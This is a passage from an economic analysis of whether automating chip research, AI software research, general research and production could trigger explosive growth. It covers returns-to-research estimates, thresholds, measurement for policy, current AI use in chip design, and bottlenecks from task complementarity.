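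Software accounts for three-quarters of the total here, despite its low weight, because AI does 20 times as large a share of software research as of chip research. But the small amount of automation in chip research keeps the total above one, the level needed for explosive growth, as long as r for software is above 0.67. If r for software is 0.825, the estimate from the chess program Stockfish, the total is 1.15. If AI did no chip research, the total would be 0.90, and growth would settle down.

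### What the ranking means

The weights compare equal shares of the tasks in each sector and don't account for how hard those tasks are to automate. Five percentage points of software research may well be easier to automate than one point of chip research, part of which happens in laboratories. But chip companies have an unusually strong reason to try, because they spend so much on research. According to *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion*, a release from NCSES, the US government's centre for science statistics, makers of semiconductors and other electronic components spent 25.8% of their sales on research in 2023, compared with an average of 5.1% for all companies that do or fund research.

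Automating chip research also matters below the threshold. In an economy where the four terms add up to 0.5, automation doubles the long-run growth that comes from a rising population. Automating another five percentage points of software research raises the sum to 0.55 and the multiplier from 2 to 2.2, while automating five more points of chip research instead raises the sum to 0.75 and the multiplier to 4.

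The ranking also does not show which sector will speed up first, because the weights describe only long-run growth. Software could accelerate for some time before chip research contributed much, since better software needs no new hardware.

### Explosive progress in chips without explosive GDP

If AI did 25% of chip research and nothing else, the sum would be 1.25 and chip quality would grow explosively. AI labour would become extremely abundant, but GDP would keep growing at its old rate because AI would have no tasks to do in production or general research. The chips-only threshold of 20% is therefore a threshold for explosive growth in chip quality, not in GDP. Similarly, fully automating software research alone would keep improving AI, but the rest of the economy would not use it.

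The model counts computing hardware only as a source of AI labour. Chips also contribute to output in other ways, so the model probably understates the effect of better chips on GDP.

Once AI does some of the production tasks, GDP grows along with chips, but much more slowly. Leaving general research aside, the long-run growth rate of output is f(output), the share of production tasks AI does, times the growth rate of AI labour. If AI does 5% of production tasks, AI labour has to double 20 times (about a million-fold increase) for output to double once.

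Chip progress could reach physical limits before then. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transistor technology in today's processors could become about 200 times as energy-efficient. If AI labour grew 200-fold as a result and then stopped growing, output would eventually be 5% higher with AI doing 1% of production tasks, 30% higher with AI doing 5%, and 70% higher with AI doing 10%. Even if the equations for chips imply explosive growth, the eventual gain in GDP might therefore be fairly ordinary unless AI also did a substantial part of the work in the wider economy.

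### The comparison per worker

The sectors also differ greatly in size, so 1% of chip research is far less work than 1% of production. For 2021, NCSES's *Domestic employment, R&D employment by sex and work activity* counts 93,000 R&D employees at US makers of semiconductors and other electronic components, and 14,000 at makers of chip-manufacturing machinery. Together they are 5% of the 2.1 million people in US business R&D.

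For production, ScienceBlog's *Snapshot* reports that 1.5 million business R&D workers made up just over 1% of US business employment in 2013, so total business employment was between 100 million and 150 million. For AI software, *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an essay from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the number of people doing research on the most advanced systems at probably under 10,000. The last column of the table multiplies each sector's weight by the share of its workforce that 1,000 people represent.

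| Sector | People | Added to the sum when AI does the work of 1,000 of them |
|---|---|---|
| AI software research | under 10,000 | more than 0.1 |
| Chip research | 107,000 | 0.05 |
| Other business research | 2 million | 0.0003 |
| Producing output | 100–150 million | 0.000007–0.00001 |

Automating one chip researcher's work therefore adds about 5,000 to 7,000 times as much to the sum as automating one production worker's. The chips-only threshold of 20% equals the work of about 21,000 people in the United States.

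Counting people exaggerates the difference, because the automated share is a share of labour costs and researchers earn more than most workers. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* estimates that the United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. Chip research accounts for 5% of business R&D staff and just under 9% of business R&D spending, so its share of research wages is probably between the two. If so, the country spends about 220 to 400 times as much on labour in general as on chip researchers. Multiplying that ratio by five shows that a dollar of wages automated in chip research adds roughly 1,100 to 2,000 times as much to the sum as a dollar automated in production.

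The official categories do not match chip research exactly. According to NCSES, they include circuit boards, capacitors and connectors, and they miss semiconductor research at companies classified elsewhere, such as software publishers. Even if the true number of chip researchers were twice as high, the gap with production would only halve. A worldwide count would probably widen the gap, because the United States has a much larger share of the world's chip research than of the world's workers.

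Per worker, AI software research counts for at least twice as much as chip research, because so few people do it. This result is fragile because it includes only work on the most advanced systems. US software publishers alone had 181,000 R&D workers in 2013, according to ScienceBlog. With that number, chip research would count for about eight times as much as software research, though most of those people were not working on AI. The choice of whom to count affects how software and chips compare with each other far more than how either compares with production.

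### How far the ranking depends on r

When only chip research is automated, the threshold is one divided by r, so any error in r directly affects the threshold. The next table uses several of the values of r discussed earlier and one from 80,000 Hours. The 80,000 Hours value is 2.5, implied by a β of 0.4 for the TFP of the semiconductor industry, which it takes from the published version of Bloom and colleagues' paper. The last column keeps the weights of the other three sectors unchanged.

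| Basis for r | r for chips | Threshold, chips alone | Threshold, all four sectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow count of chip research | 7.3 | 14% | 10% |
| Main estimate | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Computation per dollar, top GPUs | 3.5 | 29% | 17% |
| Main estimate, returns to human work only | 3.2 | 31% | 17% |
| Intel's research only | 2.6 | 39% | 20% |
| TFP of the semiconductor industry | 2.5 | 40% | 20% |
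| Illustrative low value | 1 | 100% | 28% |

TFP suits the model better than transistor counts in one way, because it accounts for the cost of making chips. But it depends on how well price statistics capture improvements in quality, which are hard to measure for a product that changes this fast. The value for Intel is too low for the whole industry but useful as a stress test, and chip research still has the highest weight when the model uses that value.

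The row for human work allows for the part of research spending that AI labour does not replace. Forethought assumed that human work makes up 60% of research spending, which is close to official figures. According to NCSES, labour made up 66% of research costs in semiconductor manufacturing in 2021, 58% in chip machinery, and 65% in the two together. If the amount of equipment stays fixed, r falls from 5 to about 3.2.

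The same adjustment lowers the weight of software more. Ho and Whitfill divide r by three, so an r of 1 becomes a third, and chip research then counts for almost ten times as much as software research. That ratio is too high when chips are improving, because better chips also provide more computing power for software experiments.

Software research counts for more than chip research when its r is higher. Forethought cites a 2025 estimate by Davidson and Houlden that puts r for software at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 3.6, software research would still count for less than chip research if r for chips is 5, but for more if it is 3.2 or below. At 1.2, software research would count for slightly less even if chips improve only as fast as the industry expects transistor density to rise over the next ten years, which would put r for chips at about 1.3.

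Unlike the value of 5 for chips, Davidson and Houlden's estimate counts gains in what AI can do as well as gains in efficiency, and it allows for the limited computing power available for experiments. Forethought's comparable figure for chips is about 4, before a further reduction for physical limits. On these numbers, chip research still counts for about three times as much as software research, instead of five times.

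When all four sectors are automated equally, the result depends much less on any one estimate. Lowering r for chips from 5 to 1 raises the threshold only from 13% to 28%, because the other sectors still contribute. Raising r for software from 0.4 to 3.6, its whole range, lowers the threshold only from 14% to 10%.

### How likely each loop is to accelerate

In 2025, Forethought ranked the feedback loops by a different measure. It estimated the probability that progress would keep accelerating if AI did all the work in a loop and nobody tried to slow it down. It separated chip technology (research and design at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML) from chip production, in which AI and robots build the factories and the chips.

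| Loop | Probability of sustained acceleration |
|---|---|
| Software | about 50% |
| Chip technology | about 65% |
| Chip production | about 80% |
| Software and chip technology together | about 75% |
| All three together | about 90% |

Chip production comes first because the argument for it relies on little data. Twice as many robots can build twice as much, which gives an r of one, and any improvement in the robots raises r further. Scarce raw materials could lower r, though Forethought argues that innovation has more than made up for such shortages in the past.

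Chip research can still have a much higher weight under this order. Suppose r for production is almost certainly 1.1, while r for chip research is probably 4 but could be 0.8. Production is then more likely to accelerate under full automation. But AI would need to do 91% of the work for production to accelerate, and probably only 25% for chip research. Forethought's probabilities are for full automation, while the weights matter most when automation is partial.

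The combined probabilities are lower than they would be if the loops were independent, because the same uncertainty affects all of them. If extra intelligence turns out to help research little, r is lower in every loop. Forethought gives software and chip technology together a 75% chance of accelerating. If the two were independent, the chance that at least one could accelerate alone would already be 82.5%, and the two together could also succeed where neither did alone. Forethought calls the exercise a rough research note, so the order of the probabilities deserves more weight than their exact values.

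80,000 Hours describes a similar division among people who expect AI to transform the economy. One camp expects better software to set off an explosion lasting 3 to 12 months, after which chips and robots become the main source of acceleration. The other expects software to contribute little, with chips and robots driving a gradual acceleration over 5 to 20 years. The camps disagree about whether software can accelerate without more hardware, but both expect hardware to matter eventually.

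### The case for broad automation

Epoch AI argues that most of AI's economic value will come from doing ordinary work. It estimates that public and private R&D together contributed about 0.4 percentage points of the 1.9% annual growth in US output per worker between 1988 and 2022, or only about a fifth. About half of the growth came from additional machines and other capital, and much of the rest came from things like better management and learning on the job.

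The model also gives general research about half the weight of production, at 0.53. Epoch AI gets almost the same ratio from the estimates of Bloom and colleagues, although it considers them too favourable to research. Epoch AI's own figures attribute only half of TFP growth to R&D. Using that share would halve the weight of general research to about 0.27 but raise the threshold for all four sectors only from 13% to 14%. In their review, Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself, whereas automating research might not. Korinek also co-developed the 2026 model, so its emphasis on chips does not come from a belief that research in general is the most important thing to automate.

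The main disagreement is whether AI could do much chip research while doing little else. Epoch AI expects a shortage of computing power to limit software progress, and argues that AI could speed up the supply of chips only if companies used it throughout the semiconductor supply chain, and probably in much of the wider economy. It also expects AI to take over many ordinary jobs before it can do everything a researcher does. If this is right, an economy is unlikely ever to automate 20% of chip research and nothing else, and the threshold for automation in all four sectors is more relevant. Chip research would still be important under broad automation, because it supplies two-thirds of the sum in that case too.

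Epoch AI's argument about economic value is better supported. A chip company's research budget is tiny compared with the wages of everyone whose work AI might do, and in the model, better chips raise GDP only through the tasks AI performs elsewhere. Chip research can therefore have the largest influence on whether growth accelerates even if most of the income from AI comes from ordinary work.

### What follows for policy

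Davidson and colleagues argue that the outcome depends on the labour share, the returns to research and the share of tasks that AI does, all of which governments and economists can measure. In July 2026, they were among the first to sign a statement calling for urgent work on the economics of transformative AI.

The automation of chip research should be easier to track because the industry is concentrated. NCSES counts about 660 companies doing research in US semiconductor manufacturing and only 60 in chip machinery, and about half of the research that the semiconductor manufacturers fund themselves takes place in California. Far fewer companies work at the leading edge. A government that wanted an early warning could ask a fairly small number of companies how much of their research spending had shifted from people to AI. Measuring the automated share of production, by contrast, would require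 surveying the entire economy.

Because chip research is concentrated, a single company can also have a large effect. Intel accounted for 16% of the world's chip research spending in 2023. If a company of that size automated half its research, and its work was representative of the industry's, the automated share of chip research would rise by eight percentage points and the sum by 0.4. For production to have the same effect, AI would have to automate 40% of the tasks in the whole economy. But the most important chip companies are spread over several countries, including Taiwan and the Netherlands, so no single government could collect all the figures or control how quickly the industry adopts AI.

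## How much of chip research AI does now

No company or government publishes what share of chip research is automated, but companies publish a growing number of examples of AI doing parts of the work. Most of these examples come from chip design, where engineers decide what a chip does and how its circuits fit together, and far fewer come from the research that makes transistors smaller and cheaper.

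| Part of chip research | What engineers do | What AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Decide which units a chip has and how they work together | Agents propose whole designs, so far mostly in simulation |
| Logic design | Write code that describes the circuits | Models write and improve circuits, including some in a finished chip |
| Verification | Check the design for errors before manufacture | AI looks for tests that cover more of the design |
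| Physical layout | Place the circuits on the chip and connect them | Learning systems search for better arrangements |
| Process technology | Develop the steps that form transistors on silicon | AI speeds up some of the calculations for printing circuits |
| Materials | Find substances that conduct or insulate better | Models predict which new compounds are stable |
| Manufacturing equipment | Develop the machines that make and inspect chips | Image recognition helps inspection machines find defects |

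### Design

The most detailed public example is Jalapeño, a chip for running AI models that OpenAI developed with the chip company Broadcom. OpenAI (2026) reported that its own models helped take the chip from design to production in nine months. The nine months end at tape-out, when a company sends the finished design to the factory. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* points out that OpenAI still had to test the manufactured chips, raise the share that work and improve the software before large-scale use.

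SemiAnalysis, a research firm that ran its own benchmark on Jalapeño with OpenAI's engineers, accepts that AI sped up the work. It also credits a large budget, pragmatic design decisions and a very strong team. No similar team built the same chip without AI, so it's impossible to tell how many months AI saved.

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its models had improved the circuits that do Jalapeño's calculations. It had also used them on processor cores based on RISC-V, an open standard, and on chips from AMD, one of Nvidia's main competitors. Ferreira (2026) reports in *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* that the models improved AMD's next top GPU by 14% in power, performance and area, the usual measures of a design. They also reportedly fitted a year of development into less than five months. Both figures are company claims about a chip not yet on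 sale.

A 14% better design is a one-time gain. Computation per dollar for AI chips has recently risen by 49% a year, so even if the whole gain carried over to it, that would equal about four months of ordinary progress. Doing a year's work in five months would matter more if AMD could repeat it, because research effort in that part of design would then be about 2.4 times as high.

Google DeepMind reported a smaller but more carefully checked result in 2025. Its AlphaEvolve system, which uses language models to write and test many versions of a program, removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chip, the TPU. The circuit was already highly optimised, and the chip's designers confirmed that the new version was correct. But conventional design software, which processes the circuit at a later stage, independently found the same improvement, so AlphaEvolve's change probably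 didn't improve the finished chip.

Claims about architecture are bolder and harder to check. *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) reports that a processor called Frostbite has 4.59 times the performance per watt of an in-order core. In-order cores are simple processors that carry out instructions strictly in sequence, so they are easier to beat than the fastest processors. The advantage fell to 3.83 times on the 15 workloads without AI tuning, and all the tests took place before anyone had made the chip.

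The three main suppliers of chip design software, Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, now all offer AI agents. They make different claims about how autonomous their agents are, but *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (Downing, 2026) finds that all the agents still depend on older tools. *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026) describes seven specialised agents that Synopsys planned to release generally by the end of 2026. Synopsys and OpenAI are also building a model to operate chip design software, according to *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design* (Uko, 2026). It is too early to know how much work customers will hand over to these products.

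Chip companies and startups are using agents too. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia is putting its Vera CPUs to work alongside AI agents* (2026) reports that Nvidia uses agents to speed up its chip design. Tom's Hardware's *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times* reports the startup's claim that it can cut design times from months to days. Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware programme, is more cautious. Futurum Group quotes him as saying chip design work is "a lot less straightforward" than a coding agent's loop of writing, compiling and testing.

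AI companies have a growing interest in automating this work because many of them now design chips. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) lists Google, Amazon and Microsoft alongside OpenAI, and reports that Anthropic is looking to build its own design effort. An AI company with a chip team can try a new model on its own designs without first persuading a chipmaker to buy it. However, OpenAI still relies heavily on Nvidia because Jalapeño is not meant for training new models.

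### The dispute over AlphaChip

Reported gains can be hard to verify even after publication in a leading journal, as with Google's AlphaChip. In a 2021 *Nature* paper, Google researchers described a system that used reinforcement learning to place large blocks, such as memory, on a chip. Google claimed the system saved thousands of hours of human effort on each new generation of TPU, according to Data Center Dynamics.

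Andrew Kahng, a specialist in chip design software, and his colleagues tried to reproduce the method. They compared it with human experts and with simulated annealing, an older search method that makes random changes and gradually becomes stricter about which ones it keeps. Communications of the ACM reports that the experts and simulated annealing usually produced better layouts. Igor Markov, who works at Synopsys, a competitor in this field, concluded that the system also lagged behind commercial software and called it a "false dawn".

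*AlphaChip (controversy)* recounts that *Nature* made several corrections, announced an investigation and then published an addendum disclosing that the study had used coordinates from commercial design software. If the AI began with a layout from a good conventional tool, that tool may deserve some of the credit.

AlphaChip's creators replied that Kahng's group had not run the method as described. They said the group had skipped pre-training, in which the system learns from earlier chips, and had used half as many GPUs and a twentieth as many processes for collecting experience. By their account, the group had also stopped training too early and tested the system on chips unlike modern ones. These are serious objections, since a test that skips pre-training can't measure its benefit.

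But a flawed replication doesn't prove that the original method was better than its competitors. When Google released a pre-trained version of AlphaChip in 2024, Communications of the ACM noted that Google still had not shown that it even matched the best commercial tools. Google's continued use of AlphaChip, including on its Axion processors, is good evidence that its engineers find it useful, but weaker evidence that it produces better chips, because a tool can save time without improving the final layout.

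The two lead authors, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, have since founded Ricursive Intelligence, a company that applies AI to chip design. *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, a podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, credits them with cutting this stage from months to hours for four generations of TPU. Even if that is right, this stage is one step in a process that, according to the podcast, takes years and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The newer claims about AI agents raise the same problem as AlphaChip. A convincing test would compare the agents with the best conventional software, giving both the same starting information and a similar amount of computing.

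### Process technology, materials and equipment

AI's role in manufacturing research is narrower. Lithography machines print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask, but the features are so small that the light blurs them. Engineers distort the mask to compensate, which takes enormous computation. Nvidia reported in 2024 that generative AI could propose a nearly correct mask, doubling the speed of the calculation on top of the gains from running it on GPUs. Conventional physics software still worked out the final mask.

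Chipmakers also use neural networks to spot defects in images of silicon wafers. The technique dates from about 2012 and spread because computing became cheap, not because of recent advances in language models. It helps factories produce more working chips, but much of this work is production rather than research, so the technique's success is weak evidence of how much process research AI could take over.

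In materials research, Google DeepMind's GNoME system predicted about 380,000 new stable crystals in 2023. This greatly enlarged the list of candidate materials, but predicting stability is only an early step. A chipmaker also needs to know whether a material works in a transistor and survives the rest of the manufacturing process.

Public accounts of AI doing research on new manufacturing equipment are much rarer than accounts of AI designing circuits, so the available evidence suggests that most of the automation is in design. But equipment makers may use more AI than is publicly known, since chip companies keep their manufacturing methods secret, while AI companies have good reason to advertise what their models can do.

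### What automating design alone would be worth

The growth model's r of 5 for chips is based on the number of transistors on a chip, which rose mainly because process engineers and equipment makers learned to make transistors smaller. The estimate therefore does not show that design research has an equally high r.

The model treats chip research as a single field. Suppose design makes up half of the field's labour costs and AI does half of the design work. Then f for chip research is 0.25, and the chip term in the explosion condition is 1.25, which is enough for explosive growth by itself. But if design accounted for only a tenth of past progress, this calculation greatly overstates the effect of automating design.

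A simple correction is to split chip research into design and manufacturing research, which includes process technology, materials and equipment. If the gains from the two multiply together, the chip term becomes:

f(design) × r(design) + f(manufacturing) × r(manufacturing)

Here each r measures how much one kind of research adds to hardware quality. If research effort grew equally fast in both kinds, the two values of r add up to 5, and each is proportional to that kind's contribution to past progress. The table shows the results if AI automates design and nothing else in the economy.

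| Design's share of past progress | r for design | Chip term if AI does 20% of design | Share of design AI must do to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.10 | not enough even at 100% |
| 25% | 1.25 | 0.25 | 80% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 0.50 | 40% |
| 75% | 3.75 | 0.75 | 27% |

For transistor counts, the top rows are the most plausible. For AI chips, design has contributed much more. In a 2023 talk, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, explained how a single Nvidia GPU had become 1,000 times as fast at running AI models over ten years. Using shorter numbers made the chips 16 times as fast, and instructions that do more work at once made them 12.5 times as fast. Skipping some calculations that involve zeros doubled their speed, and better process technology made them 2.5 times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, process technology therefore accounts for 13% of the gain.

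Dally's figures are strong evidence that design matters, but they do not justify an r of 5 for it. Using shorter numbers provided 40% of the gain, and the numbers cannot get much shorter. The other two design improvements together gave a 25-fold gain, or about 32% a year compounded continuously. If the design effort behind these chips grew by 15% a year, r for design is about 2.1, and if it grew by 25%, r is about 1.3. AI would have to do between 47% and 78% of design to reach the threshold through design alone, compared with 20% of all chip research in the original model.

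These values could still be too high for the future. Designers relied on extra transistors from process engineers to build the specialised circuits. If process technology stopped improving, design teams would have to keep finding better uses for the same transistors, and their r would probably fall.

Automating chip design still has a substantial effect when AI is automating other work too. If r is 2 for design, and AI automates equal shares of design, software research, production and general research, the threshold is about 22%. If AI also automates manufacturing research, and r is the original 5 for all chip research, the threshold is 13%.

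### What AI research shows about automation

Automation has gone further in AI research than in chip research, which makes AI research a useful comparison. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), an article on the news site Decrypt, describes a Google DeepMind report that found no significant speed-up in the company's AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed one model's unusually high score to more computing power and investment.

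Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, seemed to disagree in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Both statements can be true if AI is supplying part of the extra effort that steady progress requires. The October report is better evidence on whether progress had accelerated, because it relied on a measured trend, but it cannot show what would have happened without AI.

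Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index adds 9% to research productivity, below the 15% needed for acceleration to sustain itself. The estimate rests on very little data. Engineers at Anthropic reported that using Claude made them about four times as productive, and Claude had improved by 16 points since February 2025. A gain of 9% per point compounds to about a fourfold increase over 16 points. This calculation assumes that AI gave no help in February 2025.

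The fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. They also cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Spread over the same 16 points, that gain is only about 2% to 4% per point. Productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold to reach 15% per point.

The 15% threshold is also uncertain, because it assumes an r of one for software. If r were 2.1, the value implied by the fastest estimate of recent software progress, the threshold would fall to about 7%. A gain of 9% per point would then be enough for acceleration, though METR's figures would still be too low. If r were 0.7, the threshold would rise to 22%. The evidence leans against self-sustaining acceleration over this period, but not by enough to rule it out. The 9% is an average since early 2025, so the current figure could be higher.

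There is no comparable estimate for chip research. Google DeepMind's experience suggests that AI could be writing most of the code that describes new circuits before chip progress speeds up noticeably.

### Why f is hard to measure

Counting tasks or lines of code does not measure f, because f depends on costs and on how much additional AI labour would contribute. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The engineers reported a productivity gain half that size, and even that was probably too high. Some of the extra code may be less valuable, and engineers may spend the time they save on checking it.

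Conventional software has done much of the layout work in chip design for decades, which further complicates measuring f. The historical estimate of r already includes the benefits of that software. Counting all of its work towards f would make chip research look highly automated even before AI agents existed. The relevant share is the work AI labour now does that people would otherwise do.

A measured speed-up does not determine f either. Suppose AI makes a design team 2.4 times as productive, with the same people working on the remaining tasks. In the model's formula, f could be 0.5 if AI labour has grown about sixfold, or 0.2 if it has grown 80-fold. The chip term is two and a half times as large in the first case.

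Spending is a better guide. If a company divides its budget sensibly, the share it spends on an input equals the percentage gain in research from 1% more of that input. A company that spends $80 million on engineers and $20 million on running AI for the same research would have an f of about 0.2. Cunningham and colleagues note that even if a company divides its budget imperfectly, its spending reflects how useful it believes each input is. They found no public data on how much AI companies spend on running AI for research.

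This measure can be low even when AI does most of the tasks. If AI is cheap and human work limits progress, a company has little reason to buy more AI. A low f is then the right value to use in the growth model, because more AI labour would not speed up research much. But spending can also lag behind what AI could do, particularly while engineers are still learning to use new tools.

As a check, a company could randomly assign different AI budgets to similar design teams and compare their progress. If f is 0.2, doubling a team's AI labour should raise its effective research labour by about 15%, while at 0.05 the gain would be about 3.5%. Chip companies run few comparable projects at once, so a 3.5% gain would be hard to detect. For AI companies, Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice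 the computing power, or both. Chip companies could ask the same question about AI labour.

Chip companies could most usefully publish what they spend on people and on AI for each part of research, from architecture to manufacturing equipment. They could also publish the engineering hours spent on successive chips of similar complexity. A single figure for a whole company would be much less informative. Nvidia, for example, designs chips but has others make them, so even a very high automated share of its research would reveal almost nothing about the process research behind the r of 5.

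## Research tasks and equipment that AI cannot replace

Several economists doubt the explosion condition's assumption that enough AI labour can always make up for a shortage of people. If a research project needs all of its tasks, the slowest one limits the whole project. Suppose a chip project takes ten months and AI learns to do two months of that work instantly. The project still takes eight months, so research is only 25% faster.

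### When more AI labour stops helping

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less work on another. The main model uses a Cobb-Douglas function, in which this elasticity is one. Davidson and colleagues also consider a version with a lower elasticity, in which the tasks left to people become bottlenecks as AI labour grows.

In the main model, 1% more AI labour always raises effective research labour by f%. With a lower elasticity, this response depends on how much AI labour the field already has. At an elasticity of 0.5, the formula is:

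(response to AI labour) / (response to human labour) = (f / (1 − f))² ÷ (AI labour / human labour)

The two responses add up to one. If AI does 20% of the research tasks in the chip industry and there is a quarter as much AI labour as human labour, every task gets the same amount of labour, and the response to AI is 0.20, as in the main model. With an r of 5, the chip term in the explosion condition is exactly 1. The table shows what happens as AI labour grows while f and the number of people stay the same.

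| AI labour relative to human labour | Response to AI labour | Chip term | Effective research labour (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 2.5 | 0.024 | 0.12 | 1.22 |
| 25 | 0.0025 | 0.012 | 1.247 |
| unlimited | 0 | 0 | 1.25 |

The first tenfold increase in AI labour raises effective research labour by 22%, compared with 58% in the main model. All later increases together add less than 3%. When r is 5, a permanent 25% rise in research effort still eventually makes chips about three times as good as they would otherwise have been. But the rise happens only once, so progress does not keep accelerating.

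A field can also start above the threshold and fall back below it. If AI does 30% of chip research, the chip term starts at 1.5 but drops below 1 once AI labour has grown 1.7-fold. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". They describe a program with two necessary steps, only one of which AI can improve. Once that step needs almost no computing, improving it further makes little difference, because the other step still needs as much as before. A spurt also ends when the part AI is improving nears a natural limit. For example, code that already runs at 50% efficiency can at most double its speed.

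### How fast automation has to spread

Davidson and colleagues reply that f does not have to stay the same. Each time AI takes over another task, people can concentrate on fewer tasks, which loosens the bottleneck. Growth can still be explosive if the ratio of unautomated to automated tasks falls fast enough:

rate of decline of (1 − f) / f ≥ (1 − elasticity) × growth of AI labour relative to human labour

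At an elasticity of one, the right side is zero, so no further automation is needed. At 0.5, the ratio has to fall at half the continuous growth rate of AI labour, so a tenfold increase in AI labour requires a 3.2-fold fall in the ratio. For the same industry, starting at 20% automation, the next table shows how much AI would have to automate to keep the response at 0.20.

| Increase in AI labour relative to human labour | Automated share needed, elasticity 0.5 | Automated share needed, elasticity 0.3 |
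|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 44% | 56% |
| 100-fold | 71% | 86% |
| 1,000-fold | 89% | 97% |
| 10,000-fold | 96% | 99.4% |

This requirement is demanding because more chips and better software together have been increasing AI labour roughly tenfold a year. At an elasticity of 0.5, AI would have to go from doing 20% of chip research to doing 44% within a year and 89% within three.

Past automation was far slower than the chip example requires. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. The ratio of unautomated to automated tasks therefore fell almost ninefold in 73 years. In the chip example, AI would have to achieve the same fall in about two years. AI may well spread much faster than earlier machines did, but we can't assume from this history that it will spread fast enough.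 During an explosion, the ratio would also have to fall faster over time, because the growth of AI labour would itself speed up.

Explosive growth can still happen if people keep some tasks indefinitely, as long as the share they do keeps shrinking towards zero. If AI can never do some fixed share of the tasks, explosive growth does not happen at any elasticity below one.

For chips, that failure may matter less than it seems. Suppose people always have to do 5% of the research tasks. Unlimited AI labour would still raise effective research labour 400-fold at an elasticity of 0.5, or 72-fold at 0.3, compared with the same people doing everything. Bringing today's transistor technology to its estimated efficiency limit would take a 200-fold improvement. A lasting 2.9-fold increase in research effort would eventually achieve that if r is 5, as would a 14-fold increase if r is 2. Returns will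 probably fall near the limit, so the real requirement is higher. But if AI could do nearly everything else, the few tasks left to people would probably not stop chips from getting close to that limit.

### How strong the bottlenecks are

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) models a laboratory that divides a fixed budget between people and machines. He uses an elasticity of 0.5 in his main examples and assumes that machines and other non-labour inputs account for a third of the budget. If machines became infinitely good at everything they already do, research would go 2.25 times as fast. If AI did only half of those tasks, and the rest still needed equipment such as microscopes and particle accelerators, research would go 1.44 times as fast.

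Having AI take over more human tasks has a much larger effect. The table gives the greatest possible speed-up for the same budget in Jones's model, if AI becomes infinitely good at all the tasks machines already do and all those it takes over from people.

| Share of current human research tasks that AI takes over | Maximum speed of research compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
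| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

A tenfold speed-up therefore requires AI to take over slightly more than half of the human tasks, even if it does them infinitely well. If AI takes over 80%, machines about ten times as productive as today's are enough. Diminishing returns would reduce these immediate gains over time.

Halving the tasks left to people quadruples the maximum speed, so most of the gain comes late. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) describes the same pattern for the whole economy. The harder it is to substitute one task for another, the later explosive growth arrives, but automating the last tasks removes the last bottlenecks. The paper counts slow automation among the more compelling objections to explosive growth, but considers it unlikely to prevent such growth if full automation is possible.

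The elasticity of 0.5 comes from a 2019 study by Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, which covered hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They found bottlenecks in every field, with a median elasticity of about 0.5. But they studied how far a strong researcher makes up for a weaker colleague on the same team, which may be a poor guide to how far AI can make up for a shortage of people.

Jones also notes that computers can solve in a minute a regression problem that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up dramatically. This is weaker evidence for strict bottlenecks than it looks, because a Cobb-Douglas model allows the same result if the task is a small part of research. If such calculations made up 1% of research, doing them a million times faster would raise effective research labour by only 15% in that model.

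Jones and Tonetti have better evidence, which comes from computers' share of income. If computers and other inputs combined in the Cobb-Douglas way, that share would stay constant as computing became more plentiful. In US private business it fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computers took on more tasks. An elasticity of substitution below one would produce such a fall. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, based partly on estimates of how easily firms replace workers with machines. Those estimates mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7, but the elasticity between tasks should be lower, because the estimates also reflect firms' ability to switch a task from people to machines.

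Jones and Tonetti calculate that infinitely productive AI in all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise output by only 18% at an elasticity of 0.3. For software, which is about 2% of GDP, the gain is about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5 and less at 0.3.

The 18% is too low as a long-run estimate because it assumes that the people AI replaces do nothing else. If they moved into the remaining jobs, were equally good at them and doubled the labour there, output would rise by about 48% under the same formula. That is still a modest gain from infinite productivity in a third of the economy, so the bottleneck remains important.

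Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation produces ideas and ideas lead to more automation. If machines keep improving at the rate estimated for private business since 1950, growth rises from 2.0% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% above its earlier trend. If all machines instead improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some tasks always need people. When people always have to do 3% of the tasks, growth eventually falls towards 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people improve.

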